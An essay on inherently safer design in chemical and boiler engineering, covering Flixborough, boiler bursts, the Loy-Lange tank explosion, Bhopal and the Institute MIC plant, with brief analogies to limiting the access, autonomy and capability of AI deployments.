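# Inherently safer design as a model for limiting what one AI deployment can do

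## What inherently safer design means

Inherently safer design is a principle of process engineering, which covers chemical plants and refineries. Designers try to remove or reduce a hazard before they add equipment to guard against it. Trevor Kletz, a British chemist turned safety adviser, summed up the idea in the title of a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". For example, if a plant cuts the amount of toxic gas it keeps on site from twenty tonnes to one, a leak can release at most one tonne.

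If a plant is safer when it holds less explosive material, is an AI system safer when it has less capability? "Less" could mean a weaker model, fewer passwords, less freedom to act without a person's approval, or a smaller computing budget. Few writers have made the comparison explicitly. Kletz's slogan makes it look easier than it is, because the slogan leaves out the conditions engineers attach to the word "safer".

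### Hazard, risk and inventory

Engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. The chemical engineer Dennis Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, uses the profession's standard definition of a hazard as a physical or chemical characteristic that could harm people, the environment or property. The toxicity of chlorine and the fast-spinning blade of a lawn mower are both hazards. A hazard exists even when nothing goes wrong. It belongs to the material or the conditions of use, so removing it requires changing one or the other.

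Risk accounts for how often a hazard will do harm and how much harm it will do each time. C&I's *Safety first* (2016), a history of safety work at the British chemical company ICI, credits it as the first firm in the industry to quantify both.

Inventory is the amount of hazardous material or energy present in a vessel, a process or a site at one time. It sets the maximum that an accident can release, even when a valve sticks or someone misreads a gauge in a way nobody predicted.

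### Flixborough and Kletz's lecture

The 1974 explosion at the Nypro works at Flixborough, in the east of England, turned this from common sense into a method. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a chain of reactors. According to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by HSE, Britain's safety regulator, staff found a leaking crack in reactor No. 5 that March. They removed the reactor and connected its neighbours with a bypass pipe to keep production going. They did only limited calculations on the bypass, made no drawing of it and never pressure-tested it in place. On the afternoon of Saturday 1 June the pipe ruptured, possibly after a fire on a smaller pipe nearby. A large cloud of cyclohexane escaped, ignited and exploded, killing 28 workers and injuring 36 others on the site. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room, where the windows shattered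 and the roof collapsed. More people would have died on a weekday, because the main office block would have been occupied.

Checking modifications is the obvious lesson, and a good one, but Kletz thought the official enquiry had missed a bigger one. He had been ICI's technical safety adviser since 1968, a post the company created after a run of fatal fires, and he contributed to a separate government enquiry into the wider implications of the disaster. According to C&I, he believed the explosion was so large because the plant held several hundred tonnes of flammable material, most of it unreacted feedstock being recycled. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, he later described the recycled material as getting a series of "free rides", which made such processes inefficient as well as hazardous.

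This argument is attractive because it does not depend on which pipe failed. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd have no doubt that bad engineering of the bypass was the principal cause. They also hold that the consequences would have been much less severe with a smaller inventory, with cyclohexane kept below its normal boiling point, or with a control room further from the plant. A smaller inventory would have reduced the harm from any leak, including those nobody had thought of, while a better bypass would have prevented only that particular one.

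Kletz recalled to Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, that most designers of the time trusted their ability to control hazards and had given little thought to the size of their inventories. According to the engineers' society NSPE, the approach before 1977 was to improve procedures and emergency response and to add interlocks (devices that stop equipment when something goes wrong).

Kletz gave his lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry in Widnes on 14 December 1977, and the society's magazine printed it on 6 May 1978, according to *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). He asked whether plants needed such large quantities of flammable or toxic material, whether they could use something less hazardous, and whether the high temperatures and pressures were necessary. The idea is ancient. As AIChE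 points out, a village on high ground doesn't need flood walls. Kletz's contribution was the habit of deliberately asking such questions at the design stage of every plant.

Kletz was also more moderate than his slogan suggests. In a passage from the printed lecture, which Hendershot quotes in CEP (2012), the institute's magazine, he said he did not want to ban plants with large inventories. He thought alternatives would take time to develop and might often be impossible. Where a process needed a large inventory, he was confident that good design and operation could keep it under control. He asked only that designers "make a low inventory one of our aims".

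### Four ways to reduce a hazard

Engineers now sort the possibilities under four verbs: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimising means holding less hazardous material. Kletz's ideal is to use so little "that it hardly matters if it all leaks out". EPA/OSHA's *Chemical Safety Alert* (2015), guidance from the American environmental and workplace-safety agencies, gives the example of a plant that switched from one-ton containers to cylinders of 100 to 150 pounds to feed its process.

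Substitution means using something less hazardous for the same job. For example, a town swimming pool can disinfect its water with a solid chlorinating agent instead of keeping cylinders of chlorine gas.

Moderating means keeping the hazardous material but using it in a milder form or under milder conditions. Hendershot describes a plant that replaced pure ammonia with a 28 per cent solution in water. The ammonia is just as toxic, but less of it gets into the air if the solution leaks, so the dangerous cloud can be as little as a tenth as long downwind.

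Simplifying removes complexity that invites mistakes. AIChE reports that one plant found its maintenance crew had been reinstalling key relief valves backwards, which was easy to do because the inlet and outlet flanges were identical. The plant changed the flanges so that the valves would fit only one way. A training course by Sandia National Laboratories (2012), an American government laboratory, does not count simplification as "first-order" inherent safety, unlike the other three strategies, because the underlying hazard is still there. The new flanges made an accident less likely but did not change what was in the vessel.

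### The order of preference

The four kinds of safety measure, in order of preference, are inherent, passive, active and procedural. Inherent measures reduce the hazard itself. Hendershot illustrates all four with the example of a lawn mower blade.

The inherent measure is to cut the grass without a blade, using a string trimmer's spinning cord or, as Hendershot also considers, sheep. If a blade is needed, the passive measure is the metal deck around it, which keeps hands and feet out just by being there. An active measure has to detect something and respond. For example, the "dead man" switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. The procedural measure is to train the operator to wear steel-toed shoes and safety glasses.

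Each step down the list depends on more things going right. The deck works unless someone takes it off, the switch works if its parts do, and the shoes protect only a person who remembers to put them on. Kletz made the same point about fire. A water spray is an active measure, and its valves may not open when someone turns it on. Fire insulation is passive, so nobody has to turn it on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. Using a material that does not burn avoids both problems.

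The order is therefore a good default, but Hendershot says that it holds "usually (but not always)", and real plants mix the levels. In the EPA/OSHA guidance, a tank of a highly hazardous chemical holds only as much as the process needs to run reliably, sits inside a secondary container, has level alarms and controls against overfilling, and has written procedures for operating and maintaining it. The agencies expect every layer to have flaws and hope that the layers will not all fail at once. In the United States, eCFR's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), as amended in 2024, require refineries and chemical manufacturers to consider the four kinds of measure in this order of preference by May 2027. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed in February 2026 to drop the requirement for existing facilities, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*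 (2026).

The boundaries between the levels are blurry. For example, a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction could be classed as either an inherently safer design or a passive guard. CEP sensibly says that the label does not matter if the design is appropriate.

A more important borderline case is storing less material, which the Sandia National Laboratories course lists as a way of minimising but says requires administrative control. A big tank that staff keep half empty is safer only as long as they keep it that way, whereas a small tank doesn't depend on their discipline. According to CEP, nobody can undo the reduction in an inherently safer design without changing the process itself. By that standard, keeping the big tank half empty is a procedure rather than an inherently safer design. The same standard can be applied to limits on AI systems, many of which are settings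 that somebody can switch back.

### Why "safer" and never "safe"

A technology can be called inherently safer only in a specific context. According to the Sandia National Laboratories course, a proper claim must specify the alternative, the hazard or hazards in question, where they are, and who might be affected. A claim that omits any of these can mislead.

A design can be inherently safer for one hazard and less safe for another. A solvent with a lower boiling point can act as a barrier against a runaway reaction, Murphy and Ackroyd note, but it often gives off more vapour and catches fire more easily. A design change can also move risk from one place to another. A water works that switches from chlorine to bleach reduces the risk to its neighbours, but the bleach factory may then need more chlorine, so some of the risk may have moved to the factory's neighbours.

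An exercise in the Sandia National Laboratories course shows why it matters which population is considered. One party wants a single large storage tank, and the other wants two small ones because the worst case would be half as serious. A leak from a small tank would not reach some people who live farther away. Somebody living next to the fence gains much less, and has two tanks nearby that might leak instead of one.

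A design can correctly be called inherently safer because it reduces a hazard, and still increase risk. Small cylinders hold less than a large one, but workers have to connect and disconnect them more often, and each connection could cause a spill. EPA/OSHA similarly warn that cutting stock too far can lead to more deliveries at odd hours and more leaks during transfer. Students in the Sandia National Laboratories course also compare crossing a country by land with flying. An airliner flies at an altitude of 10.3 kilometres and a speed of 970 kilometres an hour, with tanks full of fuel. A car has far less of all this, but it is more dangerous over a long journey because airlines have excellent protection against the hazards of flying. Added-on protection can therefore make the more hazardous option safer, as long as the protection keeps working.

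### The AI terms

Hendershot holds that the strategies are not specific to any industry, but the examples (paint, stoves, air bags) are all physical. Applying the strategies to software stretches the definition of a hazard, since a password is not a physical or chemical characteristic. The engineering literature carries over easily where it deals with sabotage, which chemical plant operators worry about as well as accidents. The Sandia National Laboratories course adds a corollary to Kletz's slogan, that nobody can steal a material, or ignite or release it on purpose, if the plant does not have it.

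In AI, a *model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, computer code or other output. Its *weights* are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model. A *deployment* is a model put to work for some purpose, together with its instructions, tools, permissions and computing budget. The same model can be used in thousands of deployments.

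Suppose a shop uses a model to deal with emails about late parcels. If the model sends replies and pays out refunds itself, rather than only drafting replies for a clerk to send, it is an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools. Its *access* is everything it can use, which here means the customer records, the email account and the money for refunds. Its *autonomy* is how much it can do before a person must approve or review it. The agent has less autonomy if a clerk must approve each refund than if the clerk looks over the refunds on Fridays. *Compute* is the computation used to train or run a model, measured in operations or in operations per second. The shop's compute limits how many emails the system can handle in a day.

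The shop's model can probably also write software and analyze a contract, though handling late parcels requires neither. This surplus ability resembles the stocks that Kletz criticized after the toxic leak at Bhopal in 1984, materials that were "convenient but not essential to store". The comparison is harder to apply when the job requires the dangerous ability. CEP gives the example of a refinery, which can keep less gasoline on site but cannot make gasoline that does not burn, because gasoline has to burn to be useful. A company that uses a model to find security holes in its own software has the same problem.

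## Why dividing a boiler's water makes failure less violent

A boiler poses the same problem as gasoline. Factories want steam because it is hot and under pressure, but the heat and pressure also make it dangerous. The designer cannot remove the hazard, but can choose how much hot water the boiler holds and how to arrange it.

In a fire-tube boiler, hot gases from the burner pass through tubes that run through a large shell full of water. In a water-tube boiler, the water is inside the tubes and the hot gases are outside. One or more wider vessels, called drums, usually connect the tubes. In a third design, the once-through boiler, water enters a tube at one end and leaves as steam at the other, so the boiler doesn't need a large drum.

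In an article promoting once-through boilers from the manufacturer Miura, the trade magazine ACHR News compares two 200-horsepower boilers. The fire-tube boiler holds a little more than 1,000 gallons of water, and the once-through boiler holds at most 75.

Water-tube boilers are safer partly because they hold less water, but that is probably not the main reason.

### What happens when a boiler bursts

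Water at atmospheric pressure boils at 100°C. Inside a boiler at 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure, it stays liquid up to 180°C. If the shell splits, the pressure drops almost at once, leaving the water 80 degrees above its new boiling point. Some of it immediately boils, which engineers call flashing, and this draws heat from the rest until everything has cooled to 100°C.

About 14 per cent of the water turns to steam, which takes up roughly 1,600 times the volume of the water it came from. A tonne of water that filled little more than a cubic metre becomes about 230 cubic metres of steam and hot spray. The expanding steam pushes the air outwards as a blast wave and throws pieces of the boiler and the building.

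Most of the heat in the water plays no part in this, because the steam and spray are still at 100°C afterwards. The part that can do mechanical work is the *available energy*. If the expansion is too fast for heat to enter or leave, the work done equals the drop in the water's internal energy:

E = m(u1 − u2)

Here m is the mass of water, u1 is its internal energy per kilogram before the burst, and u2 is the internal energy per kilogram of the mixture of water and steam afterwards. Standard steam tables give u1 as 762 kilojoules per kilogram (kJ/kg) for water at its boiling point at 10 bar absolute.

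Finding u2 takes one more step, because it depends on how much of the water has flashed. In an ideal expansion, with no heat loss and no friction, a quantity called entropy stays constant. The tables give the entropy of the original hot water as 2.139, that of water at 100°C as 1.307, and the extra entropy of steam at 100°C as 6.048 (all in kJ/kg per degree). The fraction x that turns to steam must therefore satisfy

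2.139 = 1.307 + 6.048x

so x is 0.1376. The internal energy of the mixture is then 419 + 0.1376 × 2,088, or about 706 kJ/kg, and the available energy is 762 − 706 = 56 kJ/kg.

One tonne of this water can therefore do up to 56 megajoules (MJ) of work, about the energy in 13 kg of TNT. Ten tonnes can do up to 560 MJ, about the energy in 130 kg of TNT. A real burst does less work because it is never ideal.

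Almost all of this energy is in the water. At 10 bar, a litre of water holds nearly thirty times as much available energy as a litre of the steam above it. A boiler full of water is therefore far more dangerous than the same vessel full of steam at the same pressure.

Lowering the pressure, which inherently safer design calls moderating, would also help. According to ACHR News, about 20 per cent of the water flashes to steam if a boiler fails at 250 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, but only 4 per cent does at 15 psi. The customer usually needs the high pressure, however, so in practice the designer can only reduce the volume of water, which is called minimising.

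The reach of a blast shrinks more slowly than its energy. For similar explosions in open air, the distance at which the blast wave has a given strength is proportional to the cube root of the energy. A blast spreads in three dimensions, so reaching twice as far takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the energy. A boiler with one eighth of the energy therefore has half the damage radius, although with eight such boilers there are eight that could burst.

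By this rule, cutting the water from ten tonnes to one leaves 46 per cent of the damage radius and about a fifth of the damaged area. That is a big improvement, but smaller than the 90 per cent cut in water. The rule covers only the blast wave, not how far steam will scald people or where a piece of the boiler will land.

### Thurston's explanation

Boiler explosions were common in the nineteenth century. Babcock & Wilcox's *Steam* (1889) counts 198 in the United States in 1887, which killed or badly hurt 652 people. The book doubles as a catalogue for the company's water-tube boilers, but it also quotes calculations by the American engineer Robert Thurston that weaken the simple case for buying them.

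Thurston estimated how high the stored energy could throw various boilers. A plain cylindrical boiler at 100 psi held enough energy to rise more than three and a half miles, and a locomotive boiler at 125 psi could rise between half and two-thirds of a mile. Water-tube boilers usually stored less energy than the other stationary types. Pound for pound, however, they did not store much less than the plain tubular boiler, a fire-tube design.

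Engineers already accepted that water-tube boilers were safer from destructive explosions. Thurston concluded that the modest difference in energy could not explain this. He attributed the safety to "the division of the contents into small portions", and especially to construction that made it fairly certain that any rupture would be local. A violent explosion required the boiler to break up as a whole and release large masses of steam and water at once.

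The tubes all connect to the drum, so one burst tube can eventually empty the whole boiler, but the water has to leave through a hole about as wide as the tube. R. Dean Wilson, in a handbook for boiler operators that ACHR News quotes, explains that the pressure in the rest of the boiler then falls slowly, so the main body of water is less likely to flash into steam. By contrast, a sudden crack in the shell of a fire-tube boiler exposes all of its water to the pressure drop at once.

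Total inventory still sets the worst case, as Kletz said, but Thurston argued that the usual case depends on how much a single break can release at once. The same distinction is useful for AI systems, where one stolen password might open a single mailbox or every mailbox in the company.

At the Brooklyn Sugar Refinery, somebody cut off the water supply to one of Babcock & Wilcox's 300-horsepower boilers, and nobody noticed until the boiler was nearly empty and the tubes had overheated. The company reports that one tube burst, the repair cost $15, and the works were running again the next day.

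A convict tended a second boiler, at the jail in Elizabeth, New Jersey. One morning he lit the fire and waited about an hour for steam, but the drain had been open all night and the boiler had no water in it. When people saw the white-hot tubes, they closed the drain and turned on the city water. According to Babcock & Wilcox, steam roared through the safety valve, and the only damage was to a few tubes and one steel casting.

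The manufacturer chose these stories, and they are also weaker evidence for Thurston's explanation than they look. Both boilers were empty or nearly so, and Babcock & Wilcox themselves argue that a boiler in that state has too little water left to do harm. The refinery case therefore doesn't show whether the benefit came from dividing the water or from having so little of it. A tube that burst in a full boiler would be a better test.

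Babcock & Wilcox warn that water tubes alone don't make a boiler safe. They blame the explosions of two water-tube designs, the Phleger in Philadelphia and the Firminich in St. Louis, on the flat surfaces combined with the tubes. They also criticise "porcupine" boilers because the many holes drilled for the tubes weakened the large central shell.

In a much later accident, one of the large parts ruptured. The cruise ship *Norway* had water-tube boilers. Most of their tubes were one to three inches across, but a connecting vessel called a header, at the bottom of one wall of tubes, was about 29 inches in diameter. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Marine Accident Brief*, the header failed in May 2003 while the ship was moored in Miami. The boiler held about 20 tons of water at 870 psi. At that pressure, each kilogram of water has about 190 kJ of available energy,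 more than three times the figure for 10 bar.

Steam swept through the engine spaces and broke into the crew's quarters. Eight crew members died of burns or their complications. Four of them had been in the quarters next to the boiler room. The NTSB's *Boiler Rupture on Bahamian Cruise Ship S/S Norway* gives the probable cause as the cruise line's deficient operation, maintenance and inspection, which let deterioration and fatigue cracks weaken the boiler.

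The boiler failure on the *Norway* supports Thurston's argument, even though it shows that water-tube boilers are not always safe. The header that broke had about 200 times the cross-section of a two-inch tube. Dividing most of the water into small tubes does little good if the part that breaks is a large vessel connected to all of them.

### The Loy-Lange explosion

The Loy-Lange Box Company made corrugated cardboard in St. Louis, Missouri, and used steam to heat the paper. It had two steam generators made by Clayton Industries and ran one at a time. In each, a burner heated water as it flowed through a long coil of tubing.

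Such generators hold little water. Miura's 200-horsepower once-through boiler holds 75 gallons. If Clayton's coils are similar, Loy-Lange's units, rated at 250 and 300 horsepower, would have held roughly 100 gallons each. Clayton Industries says that its low water volume, coil design and safety features have "completely eliminated any chance of a steam explosion", and that none of its boilers has ever had one.

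A tank called the semi-closed receiver stood next to the generators. Clayton designed it too, and Loy-Lange added it in 1997, about thirty years after installing its first generators. It collected hot water returning from the cardboard machines and fed it back to the generators. Pressure kept this water hotter than 100°C, which saved fuel. The tank was 30 inches across and about 17½ feet tall. It normally held about 510 gallons at 330°F (166°C) and 100 psi above atmospheric pressure, according to the *Factual Investigative Update*, an early account from the US Chemical Safety Board.

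The system also had a fresh-water tank with an open vent. Water in an open tank cannot get hotter than its ordinary boiling point, so it cannot flash into steam. The pressurised tank saved fuel but introduced the hazard of flashing.

CSB's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022) attributes the tank's internal corrosion to oxygen dissolved in the water. Loy-Lange's chemical treatment was often too weak to remove the oxygen, and the daily start-up probably brought in more. The outlet to the generators was about a foot and a half above the bottom, so the water below it sat still and the oxygen in it corroded the steel. The bottom of the tank got thinner while most of the tank stayed in good condition.

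Loy-Lange had plenty of warning. In 2004 Clayton's staff recommended at least three times that the company have the tank inspected, and CSB found no evidence that it did so. The bottom leaked in November 2012. A contractor, Kickham Boiler and Engineering, cut out a disc from the middle and welded in a new one, leaving a ring of the original steel around it. Kickham's workers judged the thickness of the old steel by eye, by feel and with a tape measure. The inspector responsible for checking the repair watched only the final pressure test. Kickham later proposed replacing the whole bottom section with thicker steel, but that never happened.

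The city did not catch the problem either. Loy-Lange had never registered the tank. City inspectors visited the steam generators four times during the tank's twenty years of service, most recently in 2010, but never inspected the tank beside them. The inspection office was understaffed and gave boilers low priority, partly because the law already required a licensed operator to be present.

On Friday 31 March 2017 the operators saw water leaking from the bottom again. They photographed it and called a repair firm, which could not come until Monday. Loy-Lange ran the system for the rest of the day. One operator later told investigators that they wanted it repaired, "but we weren't freaking out about it at the time". They had dealt with many leaks before.

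On Monday morning an operator started the system as usual. At about 7:20 the old ring of steel broke around its entire circumference. The steel had originally been a quarter of an inch thick, but along the break it averaged 0.107 inches and was only 0.012 inches at its thinnest.

The whole bottom opened at once, and water flashing to steam drove the tank up through the building. CSB's early estimate was that it left the roof at about 120 miles an hour. It rose about 425 feet, stayed in the air for about ten seconds, and fell through the roof of a laundry company 520 feet away. The explosion killed one Loy-Lange operator and critically injured another employee. The falling tank killed three people at the laundry.

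A correctly set relief valve might not have prevented this explosion. The tank's valve was set to open at 200 psi, although the tank's maximum was 150. An unusually large plume of steam before the explosion suggests that the pressure may have been high, but the CSB could not establish whether it was. Once corrosion has thinned a tank's wall enough, normal pressure can burst it while a correctly set valve stays shut.

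The generators had also corroded. CSB found records of four coil failures between 2002 and 2016, and photographs of two of the failed coils, which Loy-Lange asked Clayton to replace under warranty, show the same kind of pitting. The comparison is imperfect because the tank had also leaked several times without exploding. But a broken coil can release only a small amount of water through a narrow opening, while the tank held far more water and its entire bottom could come off.

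Clayton's claim about its boilers may be literally true, because the vessel that exploded was a storage tank, but the claim covers too little of the system. Keeping little water in the generator did not protect anyone from the 510 gallons in the tank beside it. Similarly, an AI agent with very limited access might run on a server that stores the passwords for everything else.

### Was it 350 pounds of TNT?

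In its early account, the CSB put the energy released at the equivalent of about 350 pounds of TNT. That figure is far too high if it refers to energy that could do mechanical work.

According to a footnote, CSB calculated the difference in energy between the water in the tank and water at ambient conditions, about 700,000 British thermal units (BTU), and compared it with the 1,800 BTU released by a pound of TNT. (The division actually gives about 390 pounds.) This method counts all the heat the water would give up while cooling to ambient temperature, though most of that heat does no mechanical work. By the same method, a 200-litre bath at 40°C in a 20°C room contains the equivalent of 4 kg of TNT.

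The formula for available energy gives a much smaller number. At 330°F, 510 gallons of water weigh about 1,740 kg, and each kilogram can do about 42 kJ of work as it expands to atmospheric pressure. The total is about 72 MJ, equivalent to just under 40 pounds of TNT. Even if the pressure had reached the relief valve's setting of 200 psi, the total would have been below 70 pounds.

In the final report's analysis of the explosion, CSB classifies the event as a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion (BLEVE) and does not give a TNT figure. A BLEVE requires a liquid above its normal boiling point, a container that holds it under enough pressure to stop it boiling, and a sudden failure of that container. The liquid doesn't have to be flammable.

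Forty pounds of TNT is still ample to explain the damage. The tank weighed 1,952 pounds, so at 120 miles an hour its kinetic energy was about 1.3 MJ, less than 2 per cent of the 72 MJ available. If all 72 MJ had gone into lifting the empty tank, it would have risen about five miles. Thurston's heights of several miles are upper limits of the same sort. The deaths at the laundry also show why the cube-root rule is not enough for planning, because a blast of this size would have been weak 520 feet away, but the tank was still deadly at that distance.

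### Low water and furnace explosions

A small water volume has a drawback, because the water also cools the metal. ACHR News reports that the flame is typically above 2,000°F and that ordinary boiler steel loses its strength at less than half that temperature. If the feedwater supply fails while the burner is on, only the water left in the boiler protects the tubes.

Clayton's generators produce about 33.5 pounds of steam an hour per horsepower, according to CSB. At that rate, a 200-horsepower boiler uses about 800 gallons of water an hour. With no water coming in, the fire-tube boiler's 1,000 gallons would last about 75 minutes at full output, and the once-through boiler's 75 gallons would last less than six minutes. The actual time available is shorter, because metal can overheat well before a boiler is empty. Babcock & Wilcox warn that in many older boilers, a drop of only a few inches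 in the water level exposed part of the metal to the fire.

A low-water boiler therefore depends more on an active measure, such as a device that detects the problem and quickly shuts off the burner. Miura argues, according to ACHR News, that if every control failed and a tube burst, so little water would be left that the furnace could contain the steam and vent it up the chimney. That is plausible, and it means accepting a faster failure in exchange for a smaller one. A factory that cannot tolerate interruptions might still prefer a boiler that gives it the extra hour.

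Reducing the water also does not stop unburned gas from collecting in a furnace or its flues and exploding. *The steam engine*, an old treatise, describes this happening in flues that rise from the fire and then dip before the chimney, because inflammable gas can gather ahead of the dip. It recommends a flue without a dip and a damper that cannot close completely, so that the gas can always escape.

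## What smaller inventories have done for chemical plants

Much of what a chemical plant holds is material that no customer wants, such as unreacted feedstock or a chemical waiting for the next step of the process. Designers can sometimes eliminate most of it without reducing output. Some companies have done this, while others have kept large stocks for decades, often for understandable reasons.

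### Why so much cyclohexane went round at Flixborough

The reactors at Flixborough mixed hot cyclohexane with air to make two chemicals for the nylon industry. *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the Department of Employment's report of the official inquiry, states that the liquid was still about 94 per cent cyclohexane after the reaction. A distillation section recovered this cyclohexane and returned it to the first reactor. If 6 per cent reacts on each pass, nearly 17 tonnes must go through the reactors for every tonne that reacts. On average, the cyclohexane went through about 16 times without reacting, Kletz's "free rides", before the pass on which it reacted.

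This was a deliberate choice. Carver, Manton and colleagues (2023), in *Flixborough*, explain that the reaction was slow and that a higher conversion would have produced more unwanted by-products. The effect on inventory follows from a simple formula:

I = (P / x) × t

Here I is the inventory in tonnes, P is the tonnes that react each hour, x is the fraction that reacts on each pass, and t is the hours that each trip round the plant takes. Suppose 6 tonnes react each hour at 6 per cent conversion, and each trip takes an hour and a half. Then 100 tonnes must go round each hour, and the plant holds 150 tonnes. These numbers are invented, but the process at Flixborough held a similar amount, about 145 tonnes of hot, pressurised cyclohexane, according to Process Engineering's *FLIXBOROUGH 25 years on* (2000).

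Plants were also getting bigger. Turney (2014) notes in *Flixborough* that the capacity of some hydrocarbon units had increased tenfold in the twenty years before 1975. The Flixborough plant switched from phenol to cyclohexane as its starting material as part of an expansion from 20,000 to 70,000 tons of nylon ingredient a year.

It is less clear how much a smaller inventory would have helped on the day. The French accident database ARIA puts the leak at 40 to 60 tonnes, while Carver and colleagues give 10 to 15 tons. On either figure, most of the 145 tonnes was not in the cloud. ARIA reports that the cloud ignited 25 to 35 seconds after the leak began, so the size of the hole and the pressure behind it must have mattered as well as the total. Halving the inventory might not have halved the explosion, but cutting it to a few tonnes would certainly have made it much smaller.

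The site's storage tanks held 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, or more than 1,100 tonnes, which was far more than the process held. The inquiry found that the stored liquids had no effect on the disaster, although Carver and colleagues think they probably fed the fires that followed. The cyclohexane in the reactors was more dangerous per tonne because it was far above its normal boiling point and turned to vapour as soon as it escaped.

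Kletz thought the inquiry had missed the lesson about inventory, but its members came close to it. They discussed automatic shut-off valves and "dump tanks" that would empty the system after a sudden loss of pressure. They worried that such devices might sometimes add more danger than they removed, and suggested that money would often be better spent on "making the original plant safer".

The reaction has been hard to improve. Thirty-four years after the explosion, commercial plants still converted only 4 to 8 per cent of their cyclohexane on each pass, according to the conference paper *The Effect of Oxygen Availability on the Oxidation of Cyclohexane* (2008).

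### Making the reactor smaller

Other reactions have been easier to improve. Kletz thought reactors offered more scope for reducing inventory than any other equipment, because many reactions are slow and the material has to sit in the vessel while they finish. Better mixing sometimes speeds them up.

Hendershot describes a company that replaced a stirred tank for a chlorination reaction with a loop reactor that mixed the ingredients much more vigorously. The new reactor was one-third the size, each batch took a quarter of the time, and the process used half as much chlorine. If the two reactors were equally full, the smaller one could make about a third more product per hour.

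Nitroglycerine manufacturers had a particularly good reason to shrink their reactors, because an accident could detonate everything inside. Alfred Nobel's dynamite, invented in 1867, made nitroglycerine safer to handle by soaking it into an inert material, but did not reduce the quantity in the factory. Manufacturers later replaced large stirred batches with small continuous reactors, which held much less of the explosive at a time.

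When a reaction really needs a long time, Kletz suggested using a long, thin tube instead of a pot. In theory, 20,000 tonnes a year can pass through a tube two inches wide, although the pressure needed to push liquid through a long tube may make this impractical. As in Thurston's water-tube boilers, a broken tube can release its contents only slowly, and closing a valve stops the leak.

### Bhopal and the stored intermediate

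An intermediate is a chemical that a plant makes in one step and uses up in a later one. Methyl isocyanate (MIC), a very toxic liquid that boils at 39°C, is an intermediate in making some pesticides. Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary stored a large quantity of it at Bhopal.

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC) at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and reacted with the chemical. The plant was not making MIC at the time. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (US National Research Council, 2012) reports that more than 40 tons escaped and close to 3,800 people died immediately.

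Bhopal had several added-on protections. Refrigeration should have slowed the reaction, but the cooling equipment was in use elsewhere in the plant. A scrubber should have neutralised some of the gas, but it was not running. A flare tower should have burned the rest, but it was out of service because of a corroded pipe. The last defence, a curtain of water, was too small for the release. Better maintenance could have fixed most of this, so these failures don't show that the protections were useless in principle. But they all had to be ready that night because the plant was storing a chemical it had no immediate use for.

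The reasons for keeping such a stock are clearer at Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, which Bayer later bought. Over the years, the pesticide units there used from 5,000 to 100,000 pounds of MIC a day, depending on the season and the product. Starting and stopping the MIC unit to match this demand was awkward, so the plant kept up to 200,000 pounds, more than twice the amount that escaped at Bhopal. The National Research Council equates this stock to about ten days of normal production or three days of high production.

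DuPont had been buying MIC from Institute. After the Bhopal disaster curtailed those shipments, DuPont developed a process that made MIC and turned it into the final product almost instantly, so it no longer had to store MIC or have it shipped across the country.

### What happened at Institute

The owners of the Institute plant mostly added protection. Union Carbide spent $5 million on safety equipment after Bhopal, and Rhône-Poulenc, which bought the plant in 1986, considered putting a "bubble" over the whole MIC unit. Rhône-Poulenc also cut production capacity by more than 80 per cent in 1993, but largely because DuPont and other customers no longer needed the chemical. A worst-case study from that period estimated that if an underground tank released all of its 253,600 pounds, the gas could be life-threatening up to nine miles away.

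On 28 August 2008, a runaway reaction burst a vessel in one of the pesticide units. CSB (2011) reports that the explosion killed two workers and injured eight others. The explosion was within 80 feet of a tank that could hold 37,000 pounds of MIC, according to the trade magazine ISHN. The tank held 14,000 pounds that day, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Debris hit a shield around the tank, and the tank survived. The CSB found that debris on a different path could have struck a vent pipe and released the MIC. Murphy and Ackroyd credit inherent safety thinking for the shield and the nearby water cannons. That is generous, because these are passive and active safeguards, whereas an inherently safer design would not have had the tank there. The tank was needed because the pesticide unit was at the end of a 2,500-foot pipe from the MIC unit, and staff filled the tank once a day.

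In August 2009 Bayer announced a $25 million programme to remove the tank and stop pumping MIC across the site. It also planned to cut its maximum stock of MIC by 80 per cent, to about 40,000 pounds. It could manage with less partly because it was dropping most of its MIC-based pesticides, after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided to ban one of them.

Bayer never ran the plant in its new form. In 2010 it agreed to withdraw aldicarb, one of the two remaining pesticides. Local residents sued in February 2011 to stop Bayer from restarting MIC production, and a court temporarily blocked the restart. On 18 March, the company announced it would not make MIC there again.

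Institute is therefore poor evidence about how well a redesigned plant would have worked, but it does show how long a large stock can remain in place after the danger is well known. The biggest reductions came when customers, regulators or a court removed the need for MIC or the chance to make it.

### How the National Academies weighed the alternatives

The CSB had asked the National Academies to examine Bayer's alternatives, and the committee continued even though the plant had given up MIC. It compared keeping the existing process, switching to chemistry without MIC, making MIC and using it immediately, and rearranging the equipment so that the site needed less storage and pumping.

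The committee found that no option was better than the others in every respect. Making aldicarb without MIC would remove the risk of MIC exposure, but the product might be less pure, and workers might breathe more hazardous dust. Making MIC as a gas and using it at once would eliminate the risk of a catastrophic release into the community, but it would require a major redesign and, with the technology of the time, give a less pure product. An accident with the existing process would be worse for the neighbours, but the process produced less wastewater, which was better for the river.

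Comparing these effects requires a judgement about their importance. Existing safety indexes combine hazards into a single score, but the committee complained that the weights inside them are hard to justify and hide the choices from view. It recommended exploring multi-attribute utility theory, which makes the weights explicit. In its simplest form, an option's total score is

U = w1s1 + w2s2 + …

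where each s is the option's score on one outcome and each w is the importance of that outcome.

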